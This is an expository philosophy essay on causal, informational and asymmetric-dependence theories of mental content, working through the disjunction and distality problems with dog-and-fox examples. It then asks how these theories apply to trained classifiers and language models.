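# Nomic Dependence and Teleosemantic Theories of Mental Content, Applied to Artificial Systems

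## What does it take for an inner state to be about something?

Mental content is what a thought, a perception or another inner state is about. People think about dogs, Paris and the number 7, and what happens in their heads when they do consists of cells and chemistry. That is a little mysterious, because most physical things are not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* (1987) that an iceberg isn't about anything, though a belief can be about icebergs. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a technical term with no special connection to intending to do something. Franz Brentano, who revived the word in the nineteenth century, held that no physical phenomenon could have it.

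Many later philosophers tried to prove Brentano wrong, and their attempts produced two families of theory. One appeals to nomic dependence, the lawlike dependence of one kind of event on another. On this view, a state is about dogs because dogs cause it, and would cause it in other possible cases too. The other family, teleosemantics, appeals to function. On this view, a state is about dogs because evolution or learning selected it for some job that involves dogs. Philosophers devised both with people and animals in mind, and only more recently asked whether either applies to a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

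### Content and vehicle

The content of a state determines the conditions under which the state is correct. On a cold, bright morning, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false, so a belief's truth depends on its content as well as on the weather. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. On a map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the layout of the land. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of one neuron or a pattern across a population of neurons.

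Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks sometimes fail to distinguish a part of a network from what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay addressed to those researchers, gives examples from a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues on image classifiers. That paper sometimes uses "feature" to mean a part of the network, with weights connecting it to other parts, and sometimes to mean something in the photograph, such as a dog's head or a cat's whiskers. An experimenter can find exactly which units respond to photographs of dogs and still not know whether those units represent dogs or just fluffy things.

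### Original and derived content

A written sentence is about Napoleon only because people use such marks to talk about him. Its content is derived, meaning that it depends on people's interpretations or conventions. But thoughts cannot all get their content this way. If a thought about dogs needed interpreting, that would take further thoughts, which would need interpreting too. So most philosophers in this field suppose that some content is original, that is, not dependent on interpretation or convention, and they want to explain this original content.

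Dennett and Haugeland give an example of the derived kind. An American drinks machine goes into a certain state, Q, when someone puts in a US quarter. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and the owner regards that as a mistake. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter, so either coin puts the machine into Q. If the machine moves to Panama, its mechanism and Q stay the same, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and a US quarter counts as a slug. The content of Q has changed only because the purposes of the machine's owners have changed.

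A language model is an artefact that people built for their own ends. Dennett and Haugeland observe that many people are convinced that no artefact could have original content, because they think any meaning in something built for our ends must derive from us. They add that this is not really an argument. They think the most promising course is to deny that even human mental states have content of a special, original sort. Most nomic dependence and teleosemantic theorists keep the distinction between original and derived content.

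### Meaning that cannot be false

Some things in nature seem to carry meaning without anyone's help. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two uses of the word "means", which he called natural and non-natural. "Those spots mean measles" is natural, because if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. "Three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" is non-natural, because the rings still mean this when the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty.

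The stock example of natural meaning today is that smoke means fire. Smoke from a stage machine does not mean fire at all, so it is not a case of false meaning. A thought is like the bell in that it can be false, but no convention gives it its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theorists therefore generally take mental content to be both non-natural and underived.

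Grice explains non-natural meaning in terms of people's intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in her audience through their recognition of that intention. This may be right for communication, but it can't explain thought, because intending and recognising are themselves states with content. The task is to start from natural relations, like the one between smoke and fire, and explain how they can give rise to states that can be false.

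### What a theory of content has to deliver

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, put the minimum requirement as a formula to fill in:

*R* represents *S* if and only if *C*.

Here *R* is the inner state, *S* is the state of affairs it represents, and *C* is a condition stated without words like "means", "refers", "believes" or "intends". Philosophers call a theory of this form naturalistic.

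To fill in *C*, a theorist must answer two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates. The first is which states have content at all (a kidney stone presumably has none), and the second is what content each of those states has. The second has received most of the attention. The answers must also allow for misrepresentation, where a state's content does not fit the facts. A state that could not be wrong about the sunshine would not be a belief that today is sunny.

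Keeping semantic words out of *C* is necessary and easy, but *C* must also explain why *R* is about *S*. Robert Cummins, in the chapter *Covariance II*, illustrates this with caloric, the fluid that people once thought was heat. Suppose someone defines caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition is not circular, and it picks something out, but it explains nothing about temperature. Similarly, the phrase "whatever mechanism links cats to thoughts of cats" avoids semantic words but explains nothing about representation.

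On one old proposal, *C* is resemblance, so a picture represents what it looks like. But resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. A woman resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, yet she does not represent it. Resemblance also fails to single out what a picture represents. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. That is a causal fact, which is why causation looked so promising. Causal relations are as natural as any, are not automatically symmetric, and single out particular things.

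### Why it cannot mean whatever causes it

The simplest causal proposal is known as the crude causal theory. In its bluntest form, a type of inner state means whatever causes it.

Suppose dogs produce a state, X, in someone's head, and one evening a distant fox in poor light also produces X. We would naturally say that X means *dog* and that she has mistaken a fox for a dog. But according to the theory, X means whatever causes it. Since both dogs and foxes cause X, it means *dog or fox*, and X is correct because the animal is a fox. The same reasoning applies to a wolf or a stuffed dog in a shop window. Each apparent mistake widens the content of X to include whatever caused it, so X, like smoke, cannot be false.

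Fodor's general reason is that only things that actually happen can cause anything. If the cause of a state is also what would make the state true, then whenever the state occurs, what makes it true has occurred too.

Cummins gives two reasons why a theorist cannot solve the problem by ignoring freak causes and counting only reliable ones. First, if the case is described in enough detail (this fox, this distance, this light), the fox is a reliable cause of X in those circumstances. Second, some mistakes are systematic. A person who takes every shrew for a mouse is reliably wrong, but the theory implies that she is right every time. Appealing to correlation does not help either. If dogs cause ninety-five of a hundred occurrences of X and foxes cause the other five, X correlates better with dogs-or-foxes than with dogs, so anyone who assigns the content that correlates best with X will choose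 the disjunction, *dog or fox*. This is why Fodor calls the difficulty the disjunction problem. A theory of content must explain why a state that dogs cause, and foxes sometimes cause, means *dog* and not *dog or fox*.

Besides confusable animals, a drug, an electrode or a blow to the head might set off X. So might the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", but this case is odd because the listener makes no error in thinking of dogs when none are nearby.

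A second problem arises even when everything goes well. Light bounces off a real dog, forms an image on the retina and sends signals up the optic nerve, and X occurs. The dog caused X, but so did the retinal image and the activity in the nerve. The distality problem is to explain why X is about the dog rather than one of these nearer causes. Restricting the theory to clear views at close range might rule out cases where a fox causes X, but it does not solve this problem, because every clear view of a dog still involves a retinal image. If anything, X correlates better with the retinal image than with the dog, since an image of the right shape will produce X whether a dog or a fox cast it.

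Much of the theoretical work since then has tried to separate the causes that fix content from those that do not, by appealing to information, as Fred Dretske proposed, or to laws or functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no approach has won general agreement, and the proposals repeatedly risk presupposing the meaning they are supposed to explain.

### What a trained network is

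An artificial neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each layer contains units, and each connection between units has a number attached to it, its weight. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

The activations across a layer form a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. This is why researchers speak of "directions" in activation space. After training, the weights normally stay the same, while the activations are computed anew for each input. Patterns of activation are therefore more natural candidates for the vehicles of passing states, and the weights are more like fixed wiring.

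A language model is a network that takes a sequence of text tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) uses the example "To be or not to", after which a decent model gives "be" a high probability. Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

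The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight went up very slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

*L* is the loss and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a huge number of examples. In ordinary training nobody sets the individual weights by hand or decides what a given unit or direction should stand for. The comparison with the drinks machine fits less well here, because its designers did decide what Q was for.

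Training a chatbot has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using sample conversations, human rankings of competing answers or, for tasks such as mathematics, outcomes that a program can check. The weights still change in small steps to improve a score, but the score now measures people's approval or a correct result instead of fit with existing text.

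### Why the question arises for networks

Millière and Buckner note that engineers often use "representation" for any activation pattern that correlates with some feature of the input or mediates between one layer and the next. By that standard, smoke represents fire, since the two correlate. Philosophers usually require more, above all that the pattern be able to misrepresent.

Suppose a pattern occurs inside a text-only model whenever the text concerns dogs. Dogs have affected the model only indirectly, through people whose writing it received as tokens. The distality problem therefore recurs with a longer causal chain, in which the word "dog" takes the place of the retinal image. The pattern might be about dogs, the word "dog", or some regularity in how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière's "vector grounding problem" is the question of whether such states are ever about anything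 beyond language.

In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon (2026) observe that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers all rely on the term "representation" but do not agree on what it means. They think part of the problem is that our understanding of representation comes from maps, signs and sentences, whose content is conventional, and assumptions that suit a map may not suit a brain or a neural network.

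The contributors disagree widely. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise the papers, Millière and Coelho Mollo argue that language models have content of their own, independent of outside interpreters, and need no body or senses to have it. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that "representation" in AI is a fundamentally different concept from the one in cognitive science, with differences over content, use and the ability to misrepresent. John Krakauer and William Ramsey, writing about brains, contend that neuroscientists could often explain just as much with "causal mediators", states that pass an effect along without being about anything. The same doubt applies to artificial networks. A pattern that reliably turns text about dogs into more text about dogs might be only a mediator, so finding the pattern does not settle whether it is about dogs.

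Coelho Mollo and Millière state explicitly that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious, so a positive answer would not establish any of these. For example, a state in a frog's visual system may well be about flies, whether or not frogs have beliefs. Millière and Buckner cite Goldstein and Levinstein, who find good evidence that language models have internal representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to beliefs, in part because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Millière and Buckner also report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but they do not treat this as a reason to deny that the models' states have content.

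## Can lawlike dependence on the world fix what a state is about?

Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation* began the modern work on this family of theories. In Stampe's example, a photograph is of Judy because of its causal relation to her. But a thought about Judy also represents her as being a certain way, and may be wrong. Stampe therefore had to explain how a causal relation could give a state a content that might be false.

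### Tree rings and normal conditions

Stampe's main example was a tree stump. A tree adds one ring in an ordinary year, so the number of rings represents the tree's age. Stampe called the circumstances in which this works "fidelity conditions". On this theory, a representation's content is whatever would cause it if those conditions held. If a tree lives for twelve years but a drought stops it from growing a ring in one of them, its stump has eleven rings. In normal weather, eleven years of growth would have caused those rings, so the stump falsely represents the tree as eleven years old. The crude causal theory doesn't allow for this error because it equates a representation's content with its actual cause.

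The same treatment seems to work for X, the state that dogs and the distant fox both cause. In good light and at close range, only dogs cause X, so X means *dog* and misrepresents the fox.

It is hard to say which conditions are normal without already knowing what the state is about. Stampe mentions that wood-boring insects might also leave rings in a trunk. Fodor asks why such rings should misrepresent the tree's age rather than correctly represent what the insects did. We can treat the insects as interference only if we have already decided that rings are about age. Fodor also compares a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with both his body temperature and the air temperature, and it tracks either one when the other stays fixed. Nothing about the coin makes one of these its subject and the other a background condition. We can make that distinction for the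 thermometer only because people make thermometers to measure the air.

A theorist who can define good light without circularity still faces another problem. Even if X means *dog* in good light, it may mean *dog or fox* in bad light, where foxes also cause it. To rule this out, the theorist has to explain why X keeps the same content in both conditions, which is the disjunction problem again.

In 1984, Fodor suggested that natural purposes could supply the missing standard. He accepted the odd consequence that a belief-forming mechanism never produces a false belief when it works as it should in normal circumstances. He later replaced this approach with his theory of asymmetric dependence.

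### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske began with information, which he thought existed in the world long before any mind did. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition from his 1981 book:

A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities, and it can be ignored for a simple instrument. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1.

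The probability has to reflect a law, not a coincidence. Suppose two rooms are both at 72°F. A thermometer in one of them carries information only about that room, because it would not read 72 unless that room were at 72, whatever the temperature of the other. Information is therefore specific in some of the ways that thought is. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a state that depends on an object's being spherical carries the information that the object is a sphere, but not that it is plastic.

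Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown and the information that it is a dog, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that it is a brown dog, which could have a probability as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost in transmission. If a message passes through two links, each with a reliability of 0.91, and a failure at either loses it, the overall reliability is about 0.83, which is below the threshold even though each link meets it. Third, Dretske wants information to be what knowledge requires, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

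An obvious objection is that nothing is ever certain, since a voltmeter's spring might weaken or a prankster might interfere. Dretske replies that all talk of information takes some background conditions as fixed, which he calls "channel conditions", just as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the molecules of air. He admits that this has a pragmatic element, but it doesn't allow us to ignore a possibility just because it is rare. If Jimmy has a twin who sometimes comes through the same door, then seeing Jimmy come in does not carry the information that it is Jimmy, however rarely the twin arrives at that hour.

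### Ninety dogs and ten foxes

Some numbers show what the definition does with X. Suppose an observer meets 90 dogs, 10 foxes and 100 cats. X occurs for every dog, for 4 of the foxes and for none of the cats, and these proportions reflect laws and not luck. (The cats matter because the probability has to start below 1. Where every animal is a dog or a fox, no signal can carry the information that one of them is.)

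| Candidate | Probability before X | Probability given X | Share that cause X |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.45 | 0.957 | 1 |
| fox | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.4 |
| dog or fox | 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| cat | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

X occurs 94 times, and 90 of the animals are dogs, so the probability of a dog given X is 90/94, or about 0.957. Because this is less than 1, X does not carry the information that the animal is a dog, even on the 90 occasions when it is one. X does carry the information that the animal is a dog or a fox, because the probability of that given X is 1.

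A signal generally carries many pieces of information. One that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is a circle or a square. Dretske picks out the most specific piece, the one in which the rest are nested, as the candidate for content. Of the four candidates in the table, the most specific is *dog or fox*. Narrower contents, such as *dog or fox that looks like a dog*, don't help, because a fox that causes X satisfies them too. The definition therefore yields a disjunctive content, so applying X to the four foxes was not a mistake.

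### Could the lessons fix the content?

Dretske remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Since beliefs can be false, he did not identify a belief's content with the information it carries on a given occasion. He compared beliefs to the blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water. It still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it where there is only a field. No one assigns neurons such a role, but he thought learning could give them a comparable one. Suppose a teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure keeps the content it acquired in the lessons, so the belief is false.

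The proposal is that only dogs cause X during the lessons, when the light is good and the teacher is careful, so the probability of a dog given X is 1 in that period. Foxes cause X only after the lessons, and those cases count as errors.

Fodor called this proposal "ingenious but hopeless". He doubted that there is a moment when a learner stops practising a concept and starts using it in earnest, and he pointed out that the proposal doesn't allow innate representations to be false. His main objection was that if a fox produces X the day after the lessons end, the same fox would have produced X had it turned up the day before. So the lessons established a lawlike connection between X and dogs or foxes, even though no fox was present.

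Dretske cannot easily reply that only the animals actually shown should count, because his own treatment of other cases depends on what would happen with samples that were not shown. Every sample of water in a child's lessons also contains oxygen, and he explains why the child has learned *water* and not *oxygen* by what the child would do with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. Fodor also cites Dretske's view that, on a planet with both water and an imaginary look-alike, XYZ, someone who learns only from samples of XYZ has a concept that covers both, because water would have had the same effect. By that standard, the fox that was never shown also counts.

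Fodor himself supplies one more reply. If the fox had appeared during the lessons, the teacher would have corrected the child's response to it, whereas nobody would have corrected the response to a dog. This distinguishes dogs from foxes, but it relies on the teacher's intention to reward responses to dogs to fix the content. An intention is itself a state with content, so the explanation is no longer naturalistic.

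The idea that origins fix content persisted after this exchange. Artiga (2012) describes a later version by Jesse Prinz, who was inspired by Dretske's learning period. Prinz requires that a concept covary with a thing and that the thing be its "incipient cause", meaning that it originally caused the concept to arise. Counting only the actual origin blocks Fodor's objection about the hypothetical fox. However, it also makes content depend heavily on the first encounter. If a fox caused a child's "dog" concept to arise, the concept could not be about dogs. According to Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, theories that appeal to a learning or evolutionary history face a persistent tension between giving states determinate contents and leaving room for error. Dretske himself later shifted his emphasis from the learning period to the functions that states acquire in guiding behaviour.

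### Settling for less than certainty

Another response is to drop the requirement of certainty. Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, objected that it excludes most of what people and scientists call information. No Geiger counter in a serious experiment is 100 per cent efficient, and physicists have reported standard errors for well over a century, yet we plainly learn from their experiments. Suppes was also unpersuaded by Dretske's arguments. He thought that we ought to be less sure of a conjunction than of its parts, and that information does decay as people copy it.

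Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, adds that channel conditions do not rescue the strict definition. A ringing doorbell would not carry the information that there is a visitor if children in the street sometimes press the button and run away. On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes that state's probability, relative to some background data:

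P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *d*) ≠ P(*s* is *F* | *d*).

Stegmann (2015), in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, distinguishes carrying information about something from merely co-occurring with it. On a probability-raising view, a state carries no information about dogs if dogs are present on 70 per cent of the occasions when it occurs and on 70 per cent of the occasions when it doesn't. Some versions of this view, such as Nicholas Shea's, also require that the connection hold for a common underlying reason, which excludes accidental connections.

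This is a considerable gain, because X now carries information about dogs, raising their probability from 0.45 to 0.957, and a rabbit or a frog can learn from imperfect signs, as it surely does. But X also raises the probability of a dog or a fox, of a non-cat, of a wagging tail and of a nearby owner. More things meet the weaker condition, so a theorist has even more candidates to choose from. Error is no easier to explain, either. Stegmann reports that for Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini the information in such a signal is that something is *probably* so, which means "that is probably a dog" may be correct even when a fox causes X.

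Might a theorist choose the candidate that X supports most? Scarantino measures support by the logarithm of the ratio between the later probability and the earlier one:

log₂ [P(*C* | X) / P(*C*)].

*Dog* scores about 1.09 bits and *dog or fox* exactly 1, so *dog* ranks higher. But *spaniel* and *dog met on a Tuesday* also score about 1.09, because every member of either category causes X. The measure therefore doesn't prevent the content from being too narrow, whereas requiring certainty made it too wide. Scarantino, however, does not use the measure to select a single content.

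Robert Rupert's "Best Test Theory" (1999) ranks candidate contents by how reliably they cause X, rather than by how probable they are given X. The resulting ranking is similar, with dogs scoring 1 and foxes 0.4 (last column of the table). Rupert restricts the theory to natural kinds, roughly the kinds that science recognises, which rules out dogs met on Tuesdays. He also counts only what has actually happened to the individual, which rules out electrodes that nobody has implanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that sets out the theory raises an awkward case. The question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may produce thoughts of pigs in a small child more reliably than pigs do. And since a dog causes X only by way of an image on the retina, the image causes X at least as reliably as the dog does, so Rupert has to deny that such images form a natural kind.

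Baker argues that natural information cannot be false and depends on laws, much as Dretske thought, but that it is not enough to determine the content of a cognitive or biological process.

### Objections to any causal theory

Some critics object to causal theories of content in general, because people think about the number 7 and about negation, and abstract objects do not cause anything. Causal theorists usually concede the point. They reply that they offer only a sufficient condition for content, and that thoughts about numbers and logic may get their content from their role in inference. That is a fair reply, but it leaves a large part of thought for another theory to explain.

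Unicorns are harder to set aside, because they would be physical things if they existed. How a theory handles them depends on what it relates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe appeals to causal relations between individuals, Fodor to lawlike connections between properties, and Dretske to informational ones. A law can hold without instances, so there might be a law that unicorns would cause thoughts of unicorns. This does not help with Vulcan, a planet astronomers once believed in, because laws do not connect a state to one particular individual. The other option is to treat such thoughts as compounds, with *unicorn* built from *horse* and *horn*, which do have causes.

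Angela Mendelovici's objection (2013) concerns states that misrepresent every time, and always in the same way. If nothing is really coloured, as some philosophers hold, then experiences of red reliably respond to certain surfaces and misrepresent all of them. Her other example is representing things as *intrinsically heavy*. No object has that property, but someone who used the representation consistently on Earth might infer that a rock would be just as hard to lift on the Moon, and we would explain the mistake by the representation's false content. A causal theory has trouble assigning that content, because there are no intrinsically heavy things for the state to depend on. A causal theorist can insist that the state represents ordinary weight, or that colour experience represents the way surfaces reflect light. But Mendelovici thinks it is suspicious for a theory of content to imply that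 colours are real. That seems only partly right to me, since a theorist might have independent reasons to think they are.

Robert Cummins (1997) argued that we recognise cats by using a good deal of knowledge about them, unlike litmus paper detecting acid, and that this knowledge seems to require that we can already represent cats. If so, the causal link between cats and our thoughts depends on that ability and can't explain it. The natural reply is that knowledge may sustain the link without fixing the content, much as a telescope connects an astronomer's thoughts to a star although the thoughts are not about the telescope. This reply works only if someone can acquire the knowledge without using the concept *cat*, perhaps by starting from fur, whiskers and a certain way of moving. We would then have to explain how we represent those features.

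### A classifier that is right 99 times in 100

A network that sorts photographs might have an inner state D that leads to the label "dog". If 99 of every 100 photographs that activate D show dogs and one shows a fox, the probability of a dog given D is 0.99. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so D carries only the information that the photograph shows a dog or a fox, not that it shows a dog. Appealing to channel conditions does not exclude the fox photograph if the hardware was working and the picture was clear.

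D also depends without exception on the pixel values. After training, the network computes D from them by a fixed calculation, so D occurs when and only when the pixels fall within a certain set of patterns. Given D, the probability of such a pattern is therefore 1 as well. If D is about those patterns, it is never wrong, whatever was in front of the camera.

Comparing several networks would not settle what their states are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss evidence that large models come to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They argue that this evidence cannot solve the disjunction problem, because it shows how models organise their inputs and not what fixes the content of a state. Two classifiers that mistake the same foxes for dogs would match very well, but the match would not show whether their states represent dogs or dogs-or-foxes.

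The training set could serve as the learning period. In one respect this suits a network better than a child, because training normally stops at a definite point, so Fodor's complaint about the missing boundary has less force. But his main objection becomes stronger. If a photograph of a fox activates D on the first day of use, it would have activated D at the end of training, because the weights are the same. D already had a lawlike connection to some foxes as well as to dogs. And if every dog in the training set stood on grass, training alone might leave it open whether D responds to dogs or to dogs on grass. Dretske's test for water suggests showing the network dogs on sand and lawns without dogs, but those cases are outside the training set.

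The defender's best reply again appeals to correction. If the fox had been in the training set with the label "fox", gradient descent would have changed the weights to make D less likely in response to it. But someone would have had to supply that label. If the label matters because of what the labeller meant by "fox", D's content derives from the labeller's. If it matters only as part of a mechanical process that keeps some responses and removes others, D's content depends on selection, and lawlike dependence alone has not fixed it.

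## Does asymmetric dependence leave room for error?

Fodor published his own solution to the disjunction problem in 1987 and revised it in 1990. He accepted that foxes have a lawlike connection to X whether or not one has ever turned up, which was the problem for Dretske's learning period. But he argued that this connection depends on the one between dogs and X, and not the reverse. Foxes cause X only because people mistake them for dogs, while dogs would still cause X if nobody ever made that mistake. If he is right, a theorist can find the content by asking which connection depends on the other, without defining favourable conditions such as good light or careful teaching.

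### The conditions

On Fodor's theory, X means *dog* if three things are true:

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. It is also a law that something other than dogs, such as foxes in poor light, causes X.
3. Every law connecting non-dogs to X depends on the law connecting dogs to X, which does not depend on any of them.

Any other kind of thing can take the place of dogs. The name "asymmetric dependence" comes from the one-way relation in the last condition.

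Fodor requires a second cause, even though second causes created the problem, because he thinks a symbol keeps its meaning whatever sets it off. He calls this feature robustness. X still means *dog* when a fox or the sight of a lead causes it. Smoke is not robust, because a natural sign means whatever reliably causes it. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, notes that the 1987 version had no robustness condition and that Fodor added it in 1990 while answering an objection. In 1990 Fodor also required that dogs have actually caused some occurrences of X. Without this requirement, he feared, X could mean *dog* only if its owner could in principle tell dogs from anything that would cause X if it existed, including creatures that have never existed. He dropped the requirement in 1994.

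These laws are peculiar because each one holds for a single person's head, and learning, ageing or injury can create or destroy it. They also have exceptions, so a dog under a blanket can fail to cause X without refuting the law. Fodor compares them with the ideal gas laws, which physicists know to hold even though nobody can say what would happen in the impossible conditions those laws describe.

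Laws also connect properties, not individual animals. Small horses reliably cause thoughts of horses, but Fodor says they do so because they are horses, so the law is about the property of being a horse. The same reasoning rules out *spaniel* and *dog met on a Tuesday* as the content of X, although both scored as well as *dog* on Scarantino's measure. A spaniel met on a Tuesday causes X because it is a dog, not because of its breed or the day.

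### Breaking one link and keeping the other

The usual test for dependence is to imagine that one link fails and ask whether the other still holds. Three changes in the person who mistook the fox for a dog illustrate this test.

| Change | Do dogs still cause X? | Do foxes still cause X? |
|---|---|---|
| She learns to tell foxes from dogs | yes | no |
| She starts using X for cats instead | no | no |
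| She learns to tell foxes from dogs and starts using X for foxes | no | yes |

The last row shows that foxes could cause X without dogs doing so. Fodor allowed for this after an objection from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. His revised claim is that, other things being equal, it takes more change to keep the fox link without the dog link than to keep the dog link without the fox link. If *D* is the law that dogs cause X, *F* is the law that foxes do, and distance measures how much a possible case differs from the actual one, then *F* depends asymmetrically on *D* when

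distance(*D* without *F*) < distance(*F* without *D*).

She can get *D* without *F* just by learning to tell the animals apart, but to get *F* without *D* she also has to change what she uses X for. Fodor gives the same argument for water and its imaginary look-alike, XYZ. He thinks the dependence between laws is basic and the comparison of possible cases is only evidence for it.

If the dependences are as Fodor describes, X means *dog* and the fox case is an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why X does not mean *dog or fox*. The law that dogs-or-foxes cause X holds only because dogs cause X, so it too depends on the dog law. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" also causes X only because dogs do. The theory rightly counts the question as a cause that does not fix the content, although the listener has made no mistake.

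### Why history does not count

Fodor insists that the dependence holds at a particular time, regardless of how the links arose. One link can arise from another without the earlier one determining meaning. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell only because food already made them salivate, but salivation isn't a thought and doesn't mean *food*. Similarly, if someone learned to apply X to dogs by first looking at foxes, the dog link would have grown out of the fox link, but we wouldn't want X to mean *fox*. So Fodor asks what would happen to the other links if the dog link failed now, before anyone had time to relearn anything.

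In later work, Fodor spoke of concepts "locking" onto things in the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he accepted that people's thoughts are connected to dogs only because people know what dogs look like, that they bark, and so on. But he regarded this knowledge as engineering. On his view, content depends on whether a person's mental structures "resonate to doghood", not on how they do so. This gives him an answer to Cummins's objection that recognising cats takes knowledge of cats.

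Locking requires very little of a thinker. Someone can have wild beliefs about dogs and still think about them, just as Berkeley could think about chairs while believing that they were mental. The symbol need not play any particular role in reasoning either. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) describes Fodor as holding, by 1994, that content consisted only of causal or lawlike relations to the world. One problem with this view is that a thought about water and a thought about H₂O have the same content, even in someone who has never learned that water is H₂O. Fodor answered that such thoughts have different vehicles.

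### Where does the dependence come from?

Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for content, not that any actual thought meets them. When critics produced awkward cases, he replied, "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals." He meant that he could describe a creature whose links depend on one another in the right way and say that its symbol would mean *dog*.

Greenberg argues that this sets too low a standard. Someone could propose that content depends on any property Z, then describe a creature in which the right links have Z and the wrong ones lack it. That creature could make errors too, but describing it would teach us nothing about content. Sufficient conditions also apply to actual cases, so if someone's thought of a dog met Fodor's conditions for meaning *fox*, the conditions would be wrong. Fodor also tries to make the theory plausible by describing how people use words,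 so his critics can fairly do the same.

In actual cases, it is hard to see why foxes could cause X only because dogs can. X is a set of neurochemical events, which many things might produce independently of dogs. The natural answer, that X means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs, explains the dependence by the meaning, when the theory was supposed to do the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites five works from the 1990s that make this kind of objection. *Robustness without asymmetry* (Manfredi and Summerfield 1992) also argues that Fodor failed to find conditions that are both sufficient and naturalistic.

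Fodor appeals to meaning when he explains why the links depend on one another. In the water example, he says that people intend to use "water" only for the same kind of stuff as the local samples, and intentions have content. He replies that the intentions merely produce the pattern of dependence, and that the pattern would be enough for content however it came about. This avoids a formal circle, but he still has no example of the pattern arising in a system that doesn't already have contentful states, which is the case a naturalistic theory most needs.

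Greenberg thinks much of the theory's appeal comes from confusing two claims. Everyone agrees that a fox sets off X only because X means *dog*. Fodor needs the further claim that a fox sets off X only because *dogs cause X*, which is much more controversial.

Some causal links to X seem not to depend on dogs. If a surgeon's electrode can produce X, it does so by stimulating neurons, and it would still work if dogs had no effect on X. Since electrodes could presumably produce almost any brain event, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa concluded that actual states would rarely or never meet the dependence condition. A defender might count only actual causes of X, but then a patient's thoughts would stop meeting the condition once the surgeon had stimulated the relevant neurons.

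Other links depend on each other equally. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. If jadeite had stopped causing thoughts of jade, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa, so neither link was the basic one.

Mariano argues in *Double Disjunctivitis* that Fodor mostly overlooked the reverse problem, in which one kind of thing causes several symbols rather than the other way round. A dog, for example, may prompt thoughts of leads, walks and cats. A theory of content then has to explain which of these symbols represents the dog.

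### The retinal image again

The distality problem is especially awkward for Fodor because links in a causal chain often depend on one another asymmetrically, in the wrong direction. Suppose for simplicity that dogs cause X only by casting one kind of image on the retina. If dogs came to look different and no longer cast that image, they would stop causing X, but the image would still cause it. If the image stopped causing X, dogs would stop causing X too. The link between dogs and X therefore depends on the link between the image and X, but not the reverse, so on Fodor's theory X means the image.

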